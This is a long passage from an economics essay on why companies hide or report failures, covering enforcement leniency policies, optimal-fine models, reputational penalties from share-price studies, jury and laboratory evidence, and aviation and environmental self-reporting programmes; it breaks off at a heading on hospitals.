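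The offer of leniency for self-reporting is least certain after the worst accidents, because prosecutors count severe harm as an aggravating circumstance. They can still decline to prosecute, but they do not promise to. A company is most likely to escape prosecution if it reports a lie before anyone gets hurt. If someone at Boeing had found the chief technical pilot's message in 2017 and taken it to prosecutors, the company could have made a strong case for leniency, much stronger than it could after two crashes.

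The policies also make it harder for a group of managers to keep a secret. The Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement* page describes a Criminal Division programme, begun in April 2024, that offers people who took part in certain corporate crimes an agreement not to prosecute them if they report the crime, cooperate fully and give up what they gained. A company can still qualify for leniency after a whistleblower has gone to the government, but it must report as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the whistleblower raised the matter internally.

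Balt, a French maker of medical devices, was the first company to benefit from the 2026 policy. According to *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors declined to charge Balt over alleged foreign bribery but indicted two individuals. Mondaq's *DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Policy Gets Its First Real-World Test* reported that the company gave up $1.2 million in profits and paid no penalty. This was a very good result for Balt's shareholders, but the two indictments give a manager who took part in a crime a reason not to tell the board.

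In October 2026 the government began piloting a similar approach in civil cases, for health care companies that violate the False Claims Act, which penalises false bills to the government. Companies that report their own violations may pay less than half the usual amount (Appel, 2026, *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*).

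## What penalty for concealment would make firms report?

A discount on the penalty for reporting will lead firms to report only if it outweighs the chance that they could avoid punishment by staying silent. Economists have worked out how large the discount must be, starting from a theory of fines that did not include reporting.

### Fines when most offenders escape

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Catching them is expensive, so a sensible government will let some offences go unpunished.

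If most offenders escape, a fine equal to the harm is too low. Suppose a firm's failure does $100 million of harm and the authorities discover one such failure in four. A $100 million fine then costs the firm only $25 million on average, so it will not spend $30 million on tests that would have prevented the failure. The average cost matches the harm only if the fine is $400 million. In general,

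fine if caught = harm ÷ detection probability.

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) traces this rule to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who noted it in 1789. Becker added that the government can choose the detection probability by deciding how much to spend on enforcement. A $1 billion fine with a 10% chance of detection deters a firm as much as a $400 million fine with a 25% chance, and requires fewer inspectors.

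A fine above this level may lead firms to abandon activities that are worth more than the harm they cause. A penalty for lying is much less likely to do this, because a firm can always avoid the penalty by telling the truth.

### The price of reporting

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm that reports should pay the fine for firms that get caught, multiplied by the probability of detection. If that fine is $400 million and the chance of detection is one in four, a firm that reports pays $100 million. Staying silent also costs $100 million on average, so the firm will report if the fine for reporting is slightly lower, such as $99 million. A firm caught hiding the failure then pays about four times as much as one that reported it. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the fine for hiding it would have to be about ten times the fine for reporting.

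The discount barely weakens the incentive to prevent failures, because the firm expects a failure to cost it about $100 million whether it plans to report it or hide it.

Kaplow and Shavell prove that reporting achieves the same deterrence with less spending on enforcement. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, 200 of which have had a failure, and inspects one firm in four at $1 million each. Without reporting, it pays for 250 inspections. With reporting, the 200 firms come forward and the regulator inspects a quarter of the other 800, which saves $50 million. The regulator must keep inspecting firms that report nothing, because otherwise firms could hide failures without risk.

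Reporting also reduces risk, since a firm that reports pays a known $100 million instead of facing a possible $400 million fine. The same reasoning applies to prison. In the model, the threat of jail makes everyone report, so nobody has to serve a sentence.

In a 1993 paper on pollution, the economist Arun Malik independently found that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance more cheaply, according to *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021). But the saving can disappear if reports are expensive to handle. In the example, each report spares the regulator a one-in-four chance of a $1 million inspection, worth $250,000. But the regulator must now collect a payment from every firm at fault instead of a quarter of them. If each payment costs more than about $333,000 to process, the system costs more than it saves. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that some minor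 offences, such as improper left turns, are not worth reporting.

A firm might also confess to a small failure to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to inspect firms less often when they admit to worse failures. Suppose a firm pays $100 million for reporting the worst kind of failure, $40 million for reporting a lesser one, and $400 million in total if it is caught lying. The regulator should inspect a quarter of the firms that report nothing, a sixth of those that report the lesser failure, and none of those that report the worst. A firm that reports the worst failure as the lesser one then pays $40 million plus a one-in-six chance of another $360 million. That averages $100 million, the same as it would have paid for reporting honestly.

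In this model, the best penalty for lying is the largest one possible, because it keeps firms honest and no firm ever incurs it. This result no longer holds if inspectors make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if every guilty firm confesses, the only firms punished for false reports are innocent ones that an inspector has misjudged, and a harsher penalty makes that injustice worse.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small. American prosecutors have since become more generous, but their discounts may still be too small. Suppose a company makes $10 million from a crime that leaves no victims to compensate. If it reports under the March 2026 policy, it may only have to give up the $10 million. If it stays silent and gets caught, and no senior managers were involved, the sentencing guidelines add a fine of $10 million to $20 million, for a total of $20 million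 to $30 million. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of detection is above a half with the smallest fine, or above a third with the largest. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of that chance for corporate fraud was 33%.

The right discount also shrinks as evidence accumulates. A firm with a 25% chance of being caught needs a 75% discount on the penalty to come forward, but a 20% discount is enough once an investigation has raised that chance to 80%. This is a good reason for prosecutors to insist that firms report before exposure is imminent.

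### Earlier repairs

Reporting can also prevent further harm. In work from 1999 that Rablen and Samuel summarise, the economist Robert Innes showed that firms that report always clean up the damage, while firms in a system without reporting do so only if caught. Suppose 100 firms each have a fault that will do another $60 million of harm unless someone repairs it. If the authorities find a quarter of the faults in time, the other 75 do $4.5 billion of harm. Reporting by all 100 firms would prevent that harm. For dangerous products, this benefit could easily be larger than the savings in enforcement and risk.

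Firms can also make repairs without telling anyone. Google fixed its Google+ bug this way, and reporting it would not have fixed anything more. But when Guidant secretly redesigned its defibrillator, the change did not help patients who already had the faulty model. Early reporting therefore matters most when other people already have the dangerous product.

### When it pays to destroy the evidence

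A firm can reduce its chance of being caught by shredding documents, coaching witnesses or paying people to keep quiet. The analysis so far has treated that chance as outside the firm's control. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that theories of law enforcement largely ignore such efforts. A higher penalty discourages the offence, but it also gives those who still commit it more reason to cover it up.

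Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a cover-up that cuts the chance of detection from 50% to 20%. If the fine for the failure is $20 million, the cover-up saves the firm an average of $6 million in fines, so it isn't worth the money. If the fine is $100 million, the cover-up saves an average of $30 million and leaves the firm $20 million better off. To deter the cover-up, an extra penalty for concealment must cost the firm at least $20 million on average. Because only one in five firms that cover up is caught, that penalty must be at least $100 million.

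| Fine for the failure | Average saving in fines from the cover-up | Does the $10m cover-up pay? | Extra penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $6m | No | None |
| $100m | $30m | Yes | $100m |
| $200m | $60m | Yes | $250m |
| $400m | $120m | Yes | $550m |

The penalty for concealment therefore has to rise faster than the fine for the failure, and be largest for the most effective cover-ups. If the $10 million cut the chance of detection to 5% instead of 20%, the extra penalty at a $100 million fine would have to be $700 million. In 1990, Malik qualified Becker's argument for large fines and few inspections by pointing out that large fines save money on inspectors but also encourage firms to spend money on hiding.

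Lowering the fine for firms that report can also prevent cover-ups, without an extra penalty for concealment. If the fine is $100 million, a firm that covers up an accident expects to pay $30 million, including $10 million for the cover-up. It will report if the fine for doing so is slightly less than $30 million. This hardly weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, because the firm never expected to pay more than $30 million. It also saves the $10 million that would have been spent on hiding evidence. Rablen and Samuel credit this argument, too, to Innes, citing Innes's 2001 paper.

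Penalties for concealment have another weakness, which Sanchirico describes as a mixed message. They discourage offenders from hiding things, but they also give anyone who still does so a reason to cover up the concealment itself, as Toyota's managers did when they kept the cancelled pedal change off paper. Penalizing that second layer of concealment would encourage offenders to add a third layer to hide it.

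Some kinds of concealment are also hard to punish. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives as examples never creating incriminating evidence and fighting a case aggressively in court. Punishing other kinds may push offenders towards these, so it does not necessarily reduce concealment overall. If the law punishes shredding documents, for instance, a careful firm can stop keeping minutes.

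Sanchirico would rather make cover-ups harder. He recommends investigative and court procedures that exploit people's mental limits and the fragility of agreements between conspirators. Questioning witnesses separately exploits both, since each has to remember the same false story and may worry that another will abandon it. The offer not to prosecute the first participant who reports a corporate crime exploits the same worry.

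### Why liars keep lying

Someone who has already lied has less reason to report than someone who hasn't. Suppose the firm with the $10 million cover-up would pay $49 million if it reports, but $100 million for the failure and another $100 million for concealment if it is caught hiding. Before the cover-up, the firm should report, because hiding would cost it $50 million on average, which is the $10 million plus a 20% chance of paying $200 million.

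Suppose a manager panics and orders the cover-up anyway. Once the $10 million is spent, staying silent costs the firm another $40 million on average, so reporting at $49 million is no longer worthwhile. The regulator probably won't still offer that figure anyway, because the firm has now committed a second offence. If a late confession earned no discount, it would cost the full $200 million.

A firm that has lied once may also have little reason not to lie again. When the regulator asks a follow-up question, the firm must either admit the first lie or tell another. If the first lie already carries the maximum penalty, a second lie doesn't increase the penalty and may keep the chance of detection low.

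Economists call the remedy marginal deterrence, which means punishing each further step more severely than the last. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a kidnapper, who needs a reason not to kill the victim. Penalties for lying could likewise rise with every false statement or month of silence. But a penalty can rise only if it starts below the maximum, so the first lie would carry a lighter penalty and more firms may risk it. Leniency for late confessions has a similar drawback, because a firm can lie first and confess if an investigation starts to go badly.

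### Can leniency make misconduct pay?

*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to discounts for reporting. It considers a firm that breaks the law on purpose because the profits exceed any fine it will have to pay. If the firm knows that reporting will halve the fine, it can plan to do more harm while the scheme lasts and then report.

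In one model, a firm divides its resources between a useful activity and a harmful one. In each period, the authorities have a 40% chance of discovering the harm. If they do, the firm must stop the harmful activity and pay a fine based on all its illegal profits so far. The firm can also report itself at the start of any period, in which case it must stop but pays a smaller fine. This discount makes the misconduct end sooner, but it also makes it more profitable, so the firm does more of it in each period.

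The table gives the total harm the firm is expected to do, in the model's own units.

| Share of illegal profits the full fine takes | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| One third | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| One sixth | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

When the fine takes two thirds of the profits, a 50% discount leads the firm to put 16% of its resources into misconduct instead of 6%. The firm reports in the third period, but by then it has done more harm than it would have without the offer. When fines are low, the discount helps slightly, because the firm was already doing a lot of harm and a smaller fine hardly changes its behaviour. Admati and colleagues conclude that governments should raise fines instead. In their figures, doubling the fine from one third of the profits to two thirds cuts harm by almost half, far more than any discount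 does.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the discount for reporting should be only just large enough to make the firm report. Suppose a firm could gain $70 million by cutting corners in a way that does $100 million of harm. If the fine is $400 million and the chance of detection is one in four, a firm that doesn't report faces an expected fine of $100 million. A 75% discount reduces the fine for reporting to the same $100 million, so cutting corners doesn't pay. A 90% discount reduces it to $40 million, so the firm could cut corners, report the harm and still come out $30 million ahead.

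A government can also widen the gap by raising the penalty for concealment. Suppose reporting an accident costs a firm $100 million and getting caught hiding it costs $200 million, again with a one-in-four chance of detection. Firms will hide accidents, because hiding costs them only $50 million on average. Halving the cost of reporting or doubling the penalty for getting caught would make the two options cost the same on average, but only the higher penalty makes firms expect to pay for all the harm they do.

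This reply works less well when governments cannot raise fines, which is what worries Admati and her colleagues, or when the misconduct is continuing. A firm that reports a continuing scheme has to end it, so the discount must make up for the lost illegal profits as well as the chance of never being caught. However, Admati and her colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the savings in enforcement that Kaplow and Shavell emphasise.

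The objection also applies, less directly, to accidents. Firms don't plan accidents, but they do decide how much to spend on preventing them. If reporting an accident costs a firm less than the harm it causes, the firm will spend too little. Rablen and Samuel found that even a well-designed reporting system can reduce compliance, depending on how competitive the market is and whether large firms cost more to inspect. In their model, society still gains overall because the savings on enforcement are worth more than the lost compliance.

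### Fines nobody can pay and odds nobody knows

All these calculations assume that firms can pay the fines. Suppose the firm facing the $400 million fine is worth only $250 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, concealment would cost it at most $62.5 million on average, so it will not report if reporting costs more than that, even though the failure did $100 million of harm. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to 40% before it could charge the full $100 million for a reported failure. Takata escaped a larger fine because it could not pay one.

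The calculations also require knowing the chance of detection. Dyck and colleagues' range of 24% to 45% would put the right fine for $100 million of harm between $222 million and $417 million. If lawmakers assumed 45% and the truth was 24%, hiding would cost a firm about $53 million on average and reporting would cost $100 million, so the firm would not report. A firm also acts on its own estimate. If it knows its fault leaves no trace, it may put the chance at 5%, and no standard discount will persuade it to report. Regulators could offer larger discounts for faults that are harder to detect, but they would need to know which faults those are.

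Finally, the simplest models treat the firm as one person who decides whether to report and pays any fine. Polinsky and Shavell show that this simplification is harmless if a company and its employees can agree between themselves who bears a fine, because it then makes no difference which of them the government fines. But a company can do little worse to an employee than dismiss him, and that may not be enough to stop him lying. Polinsky and Shavell therefore see a case for imprisoning individuals even when the company can pay its fine.

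Admati and colleagues are more pessimistic, because shareholders who profit from misconduct can change managers' pay to keep it going. In one of their examples, a modest fine on the company cuts harm from 9.0 to 7.65 if the manager's contract stays the same. But the fine also gives the manager less reason to work hard, so shareholders raise her stake in the company from 0.40% to 0.42%. Harm then rises to 8.17, undoing almost 40% of the improvement. If the government fines the manager instead, the company can often pay the fine for her or buy insurance that does, but it cannot take on a prison sentence for her.

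## Do investors, juries and the public punish concealment too?

When a firm is caught hiding a failure, customers may leave, lenders may charge more and jurors may add punitive damages. These losses could deter concealment even where regulators set fines too low, but only if people are reacting to the concealment and not just to the failure.

### False accounts

Economists use share prices to estimate the cost of lost trust. They measure how much market value a company loses when its misconduct becomes public, adjust for movements in the wider market, and subtract the fines and compensation it pays. The remainder, which they call the reputational loss, represents the profits investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer it worse terms.

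*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to American companies accused of falsifying their accounts. It covered all 585 cases that the SEC and the Justice Department began between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. Fines and shareholder settlements averaged less than $24 million per company.

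When a company has published false accounts, an estimate of its reputational loss also has to exclude the drop in value that comes from correcting the figures. Suppose a company would be worth $150 million with honest accounts, but false figures have raised its value to $165 million. When the truth comes out, its value should fall by $15 million even if nobody holds the lie against it. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from the assets that companies later wrote off. Among the 384 companies with enough data, it made up about 25% of the total loss, and legal penalties made up another 9%. The remaining two thirds was reputational loss, about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

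So for every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. If the legal penalties were the only extra cost, lying would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above about 74%. The reputational loss lowers that threshold to about 25%. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of the actual chance is 33%, which is between the two thresholds, so lost reputation may be what makes false accounts unprofitable on average. This calculation treats the inflated dollar as a real gain, which it is only for shareholders who sell before the truth comes out.

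The reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the other categories, so it covers more than lost trust. Karpoff and colleagues include in it the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls. It would also include the effect of any bad news about the business that the corrected accounts did not show. But when Karpoff and colleagues increased the correction for false figures by 50%, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties.

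### Customers, investors and strangers

Polluters seem to lose almost nothing beyond their legal costs. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the fall in a polluter's market value was about the size of its legal penalties. They studied 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Shares fell 1.69% on average in the two days around the first report of an allegation. In the 148 cases with known penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while its shares fell only 0.62%. Without the cases that first became public at settlement, lost reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, too little to distinguish from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original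 data and newer cases, and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

One explanation is that a polluter's victims, such as people who live beside a dirty river, usually do no business with it, so they cannot charge it more for loans or stop buying its products. But investors misled by false accounts can sell their shares and demand a higher return before lending the company money again.

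*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) tested this explanation on British companies. American cases are hard to study because the news usually comes out in pieces over several years. In Britain, the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange generally announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine, and lawsuits by investors were very rare. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day.

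From 341 announcements between January 2001 and January 2011, the economists kept 40 that involved listed companies and were not complicated by leaks or other news. In 26 cases the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or by telling the stock market important news late. Shares in these companies fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. In the other 14 cases the victims were outsiders, and shares rose by an average of 0.24%, which could easily be chance. Larger fines do not explain the difference, because fines were slightly higher in the cases that harmed outsiders.

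| Misconduct | Who was harmed | Cases | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts (US) | Investors | 384 | About 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| Mis-selling, late announcements and similar (UK) | Customers and investors | 26 | About 7 times the fines and compensation |
| Weak money-laundering checks, unreported trades and similar (UK) | Outsiders | 14 | None detected |
| Pollution (US) | Mostly outsiders | 148 | None detected |

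Armour and colleagues checked whether shares fell because companies had to give up a profitable practice, rather than because people trusted them less. They compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertising, with misconduct that did not, such as failing to protect customers' data. Shares fell no further when the misconduct had been profitable, though with only 26 cases they could have missed a modest difference.

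Investors therefore seem to punish companies much more for deceiving or mistreating the people they do business with than for harming strangers. The punishment seems to depend on who the victim is, not on whether the company lied. Half of the 14 British cases that harmed outsiders were failures to report trades as the rules required. Some of these failures may have been careless, but they kept information from a regulator, and investors showed no sign of punishing the companies for it.

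By this rule, Guidant should have lost more trust than DuPont, because Guidant misled the doctors who chose its defibrillators, while DuPont's silence mainly affected people living near its plant rather than the buyers of Teflon pans. A falling share price can't be relied on to discipline a company whose failures mainly hurt outsiders, so more of that discipline has to come from fines and lawsuits.

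### Cyber-attacks that companies hid

None of these studies compares companies that hid a failure with companies that disclosed a similar one. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a summary of research by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, comes closer. It covers cyber-attacks on American public companies between 2010 and 2015, and separates those that companies disclosed immediately from those they kept quiet about until someone outside found out, such as a customer whose data had been stolen.

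| | Fall in share value over three days | Fall over a month |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered a hidden attack | 1.5% | 3.56% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the monthly figures are $72 million for a disclosed attack and $356 million for a hidden one. Amir, Levi and Livne conclude that the figures differ because companies hide the worse attacks, not because hiding an attack makes it five times as expensive. They checked severity with two measures that do not depend on share prices: the companies' own estimates of the damage, and an index based on the type of data, the number of stolen records and the source of the breach. The hidden attacks were more severe by both measures. The same selection bias makes hiding look more expensive in famous scandals.

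The share prices cannot show how much of the gap is a penalty for silence. If the hidden and disclosed attacks were equally bad, disclosing a hidden attack would have cost 0.72%, and hiding it would have paid if the chance of discovery was below about 20%. If severity explains half of the gap, disclosure would have cost 2.14%, and hiding would have paid if the chance of discovery was below 60%. If severity explains the whole gap, investors did not punish the silence at all.

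Companies also had reason to think they could hide an attack without being caught. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in those six years, while Verizon, the telecoms company, counted more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector. Verizon's total includes many small firms with no duty to inform investors, so public companies did not necessarily hide almost every attack. The three researchers suspect that companies mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits, which follow nearly every disclosure. They estimate that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already saw at least a 40% chance that one had happened. The companies that stayed silent had fewer analysts following them and weaker corporate governance.

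### A jury and Tesla's missing data

Jurors can respond to concealment more directly than investors, because in some cases they can award punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla* is a recent example. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

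In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It ordered the company to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The punitive damages were nearly five times the compensation, even though the jury blamed the driver more than the company.

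The plaintiffs' lawyers said Tesla had hidden or lost data and video recorded in the seconds before the crash, which their expert later recovered. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly believed it did not have the data. If that is true, Tesla was careless with the evidence but did not conceal it.

The plaintiffs gave jurors other reasons besides the missing data not to trust Tesla. Their lead lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed the company was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Jurors also heard public statements about the system by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla later objected to the use of these statements, Electrek (2026) reported. The jury gave no reasons for the $200 million, so nobody can tell how much of it, if any, was for the missing data rather than for the marketing or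 the design of Autopilot itself.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, filed a brief arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

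Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. If the court removes the punitive damages but leaves the rest, the company will pay $42.6 million, less than the settlement would have cost. Even if the court upholds the whole award, a single verdict is weak evidence of how juries usually treat concealment.

### Paying to punish a liar

In a laboratory, researchers can hold the harm constant and change only whether someone lied. Brandts and Charness, in *Truth or Consequences*, did this in 2003 with 212 people at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants played in pairs for units worth $1.50 each. One player, the sender, told the other, the receiver, whether he planned to play fairly or selfishly, but could then do either. If the receiver went along, as nearly all did, fair play gave the sender 6 units and the receiver 9, while selfish play gave them 12 and 3. After selfish play, the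 receiver could cut both payoffs to 2 units, giving up $1.50 to take $15 from the sender.

Receivers were about twice as likely to punish a sender who had falsely promised to play fairly as one who had announced selfish play, even though both could end up with the same 12 units. Receivers who cared only about money, or only about how it was shared, would have treated the two senders alike.

| When receivers decided | Punished selfish play after a lie | Punished selfish play after the truth |
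|---|---|---|
| In advance, before knowing what the sender had done | 19 of 69 (28%) | 5 of 40 (12%) |
| After seeing what the sender had done | 9 of 16 (56%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

The groups are small, especially in the second row, where two or three different decisions would have changed the result noticeably. But the same pattern appeared with both methods, and a difference as large as the combined one would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Receivers were about twice as likely to punish when reacting to something that had actually happened. Many still did not punish. Of the 16 who had just discovered that the sender had lied to them, 7 kept their 3 units and let the liar keep 12.

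The experiment models a broken promise better than a cover-up. The sender lied first and then deliberately acted unfairly, like a company that boasts about its safety and then knowingly neglects it. The experiment did not test how people react to a firm that has an accident and then lies to hide it.

People can also feel betrayed when nobody has lied. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied reactions to harm caused by people or products meant to protect against it. Participants wanted harsher punishment for the same harmful act when it broke a duty to protect the victim. When choosing between two airbags, smoke alarms or vaccines, most people preferred the less safe one if the safer one had a 0.01% chance of causing the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Most chose the safer product when it carried an equally small risk of a different kind of harm. Makers of airbags and defibrillators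 may therefore face unusual anger over a defect even if they report it immediately, so concealment may not explain all the anger at Takata and Guidant.

Punishing a company is also harder than punishing another player in a laboratory experiment. The receivers always found out about the lie, and they could take ten times as much from the liar as they gave up themselves. Customers may never learn that a company lied, and each can hurt it only slightly by leaving. Some cannot easily leave, such as a patient with the company's defibrillator in her chest.

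## Do harsh penalties for concealment produce honest reporting?

Investors and jurors can punish concealment only after someone has exposed it. For decades, aviation and environmental regulators have tried to get the truth earlier by promising leniency to people and firms that report their own mistakes. Some hospitals now disclose their own mistakes to patients without being asked.

### Pilots and airlines

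On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots about this near miss, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else.

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon had NASA run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a report. NASA returns the strip with her name on it as a stamped receipt and removes anything else that could identify her. The FAA cannot use the report against her. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her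 licence if she reported within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years.

Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and incompetence get no protection. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to crash investigators, with the names still attached. So a pilot cannot use the programme to excuse falsifying a logbook, for which her licence could be revoked.

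A pilot loses almost nothing by reporting an honest mistake. Reporting doesn't raise her chance of getting caught, and it protects her if she is caught. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, she is better off reporting however small the probability of detection is. NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a pilot training company. That shows pilots use the system, but not how many mistakes still go unreported. It is also hard to say how much safer the reports have made flying, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same years.

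Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection affects reporting. A 2001 law required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, made failure to report punishable, and offered confidentiality and immunity to those who reported. Danish controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system began and about 980 in its first year. Many of the 980 described minor events that controllers would not have reported before. The law also introduced the penalty and the protection together, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from each.

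The FAA has a different programme for companies. An airline that reports its own violation can avoid a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline acted immediately, then developed a comprehensive fix, the aviation news service AIN reported in *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). In the version for drug and alcohol testing, the airline must also report before the FAA finds out, and it gets no protection for a violation discovered during an inspection or in connection with an accident (AIN, 2018).

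Companies can misuse such a programme, as Southwest Airlines did. In 2007 it kept flying planes that had missed compulsory checks for cracks in the fuselage. The planes made another 1,451 flights, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA inspector encouraged Southwest to avoid a penalty by reporting the violation under the programme. The FAA accepted the report, although it had already accepted several others from Southwest about missed safety directives. Southwest paid $7.5 million only after FAA whistleblowers took the matter to Congress.

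A later investigation found that the FAA's Southwest office had accepted voluntary disclosures of several events that did not qualify, including two accidents in 2019. The Department of Transportation sent the findings to the office that handles federal whistleblowers. If a regulator forgives whatever an airline reports, the airline has a reason to report problems but little reason to fix them.

### Polluters

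Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has offered a similar bargain under its Audit Policy. A firm that reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and corrects it, usually within 60 days, can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. If the firm found the violation by chance rather than through regular audits, the EPA cuts that part by only 75%. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. The agency can still collect whatever the firm saved by breaking the rules. If a plant skipped $50,000 of compulsory tests, it may have to pay the $50,000, so it cannot profit by planning to skip the tests and confess later. Recovering these savings addresses much of Admati and colleagues' objection to leniency.

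Nearly 28,000 facilities used the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures that EHS Daily Advisor quotes. In the 2025 financial year, disclosures and audit agreements with new owners covered 957 facilities, according to the EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*.

Most of the violations that firms have confessed to were minor. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) cites work by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that more than 90% of disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. They suspected that some firms might be confessing to minor violations to distract inspectors from worse ones. The EPA has refused leniency on the grounds of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. That may reassure firms, but it may also mean that firms with serious violations rarely report them.

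In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2008) tested whether the firms that did come forward became cleaner. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that had similar records of inspections and violations under the Clean Air Act. After disclosing, a facility had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than expected from its matches, and inspections fell by 17%. The published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) reported that the firms also complied better with the law.

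The improvement may not have come from the policy. Matching makes the facilities look alike beforehand, but a plant might later get a new manager who both reports old violations and repairs leaking tanks. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, so fewer reports may not mean fewer releases. However, a plant that has just reported a violation seems unlikely to start hiding releases.

Stafford used data on 630,862 facilities that handle hazardous waste to study how inspectors treated firms that disclosed their own violations. On average, disclosing a violation in 2001 cut a facility's chance of inspection in 2002 by four fifths. Stafford found the largest drop among facilities with poor records, whereas Toffel and Short detected no drop for such facilities.

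| Change after disclosure | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection the next year, typical facility (Stafford) | From 1.57% to 0.12% | From 15.33% to 0.08% |
| Number of inspections (Toffel and Short, 2008) | 23% fewer | No detectable change |
| Accidental toxic releases (Toffel and Short, 2008) | 23% fewer | No detectable change |

The two studies covered different laws, and Toffel and Short followed facilities for up to five years instead of one. Stafford's estimates also rest on few disclosures, since only about one facility in 2,000 disclosed anything in 2001. If those estimates are right, a plant with a bad record could report a paperwork error and face almost no inspections for a year. Stafford warns that firms might use that year to commit more serious violations.

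### Companies under investigation for false accounts

Companies that help investigators are more likely to face charges, but they pay less. In 2012 the accounting researcher Rebecca Files studied 127 companies that the SEC had penalised after they corrected their accounts. Those that had announced an independent investigation of themselves paid $37.4 million less on average.

*The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation* (Files, Martin and Rasmussen, 2012) extended the work to 1,059 cases from 1978 to 2011. Cooperation raised the probability that the authorities would charge the company itself, and not just its employees, from 75.7% to 87.5%, but it also cut the company's penalty by about 35%. Multiplying the two effects gives an expected penalty about 25% lower for companies that cooperated.

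But all these companies were already facing enforcement action. A company that nobody suspects needs a much larger discount to make reporting worthwhile, about two thirds if its chance of getting caught is one in three. A company already under suspicion may hand over documents for a discount of 25% or 35%, but an unsuspected company will rarely start an investigation by reporting itself for that amount.

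### Hospitals

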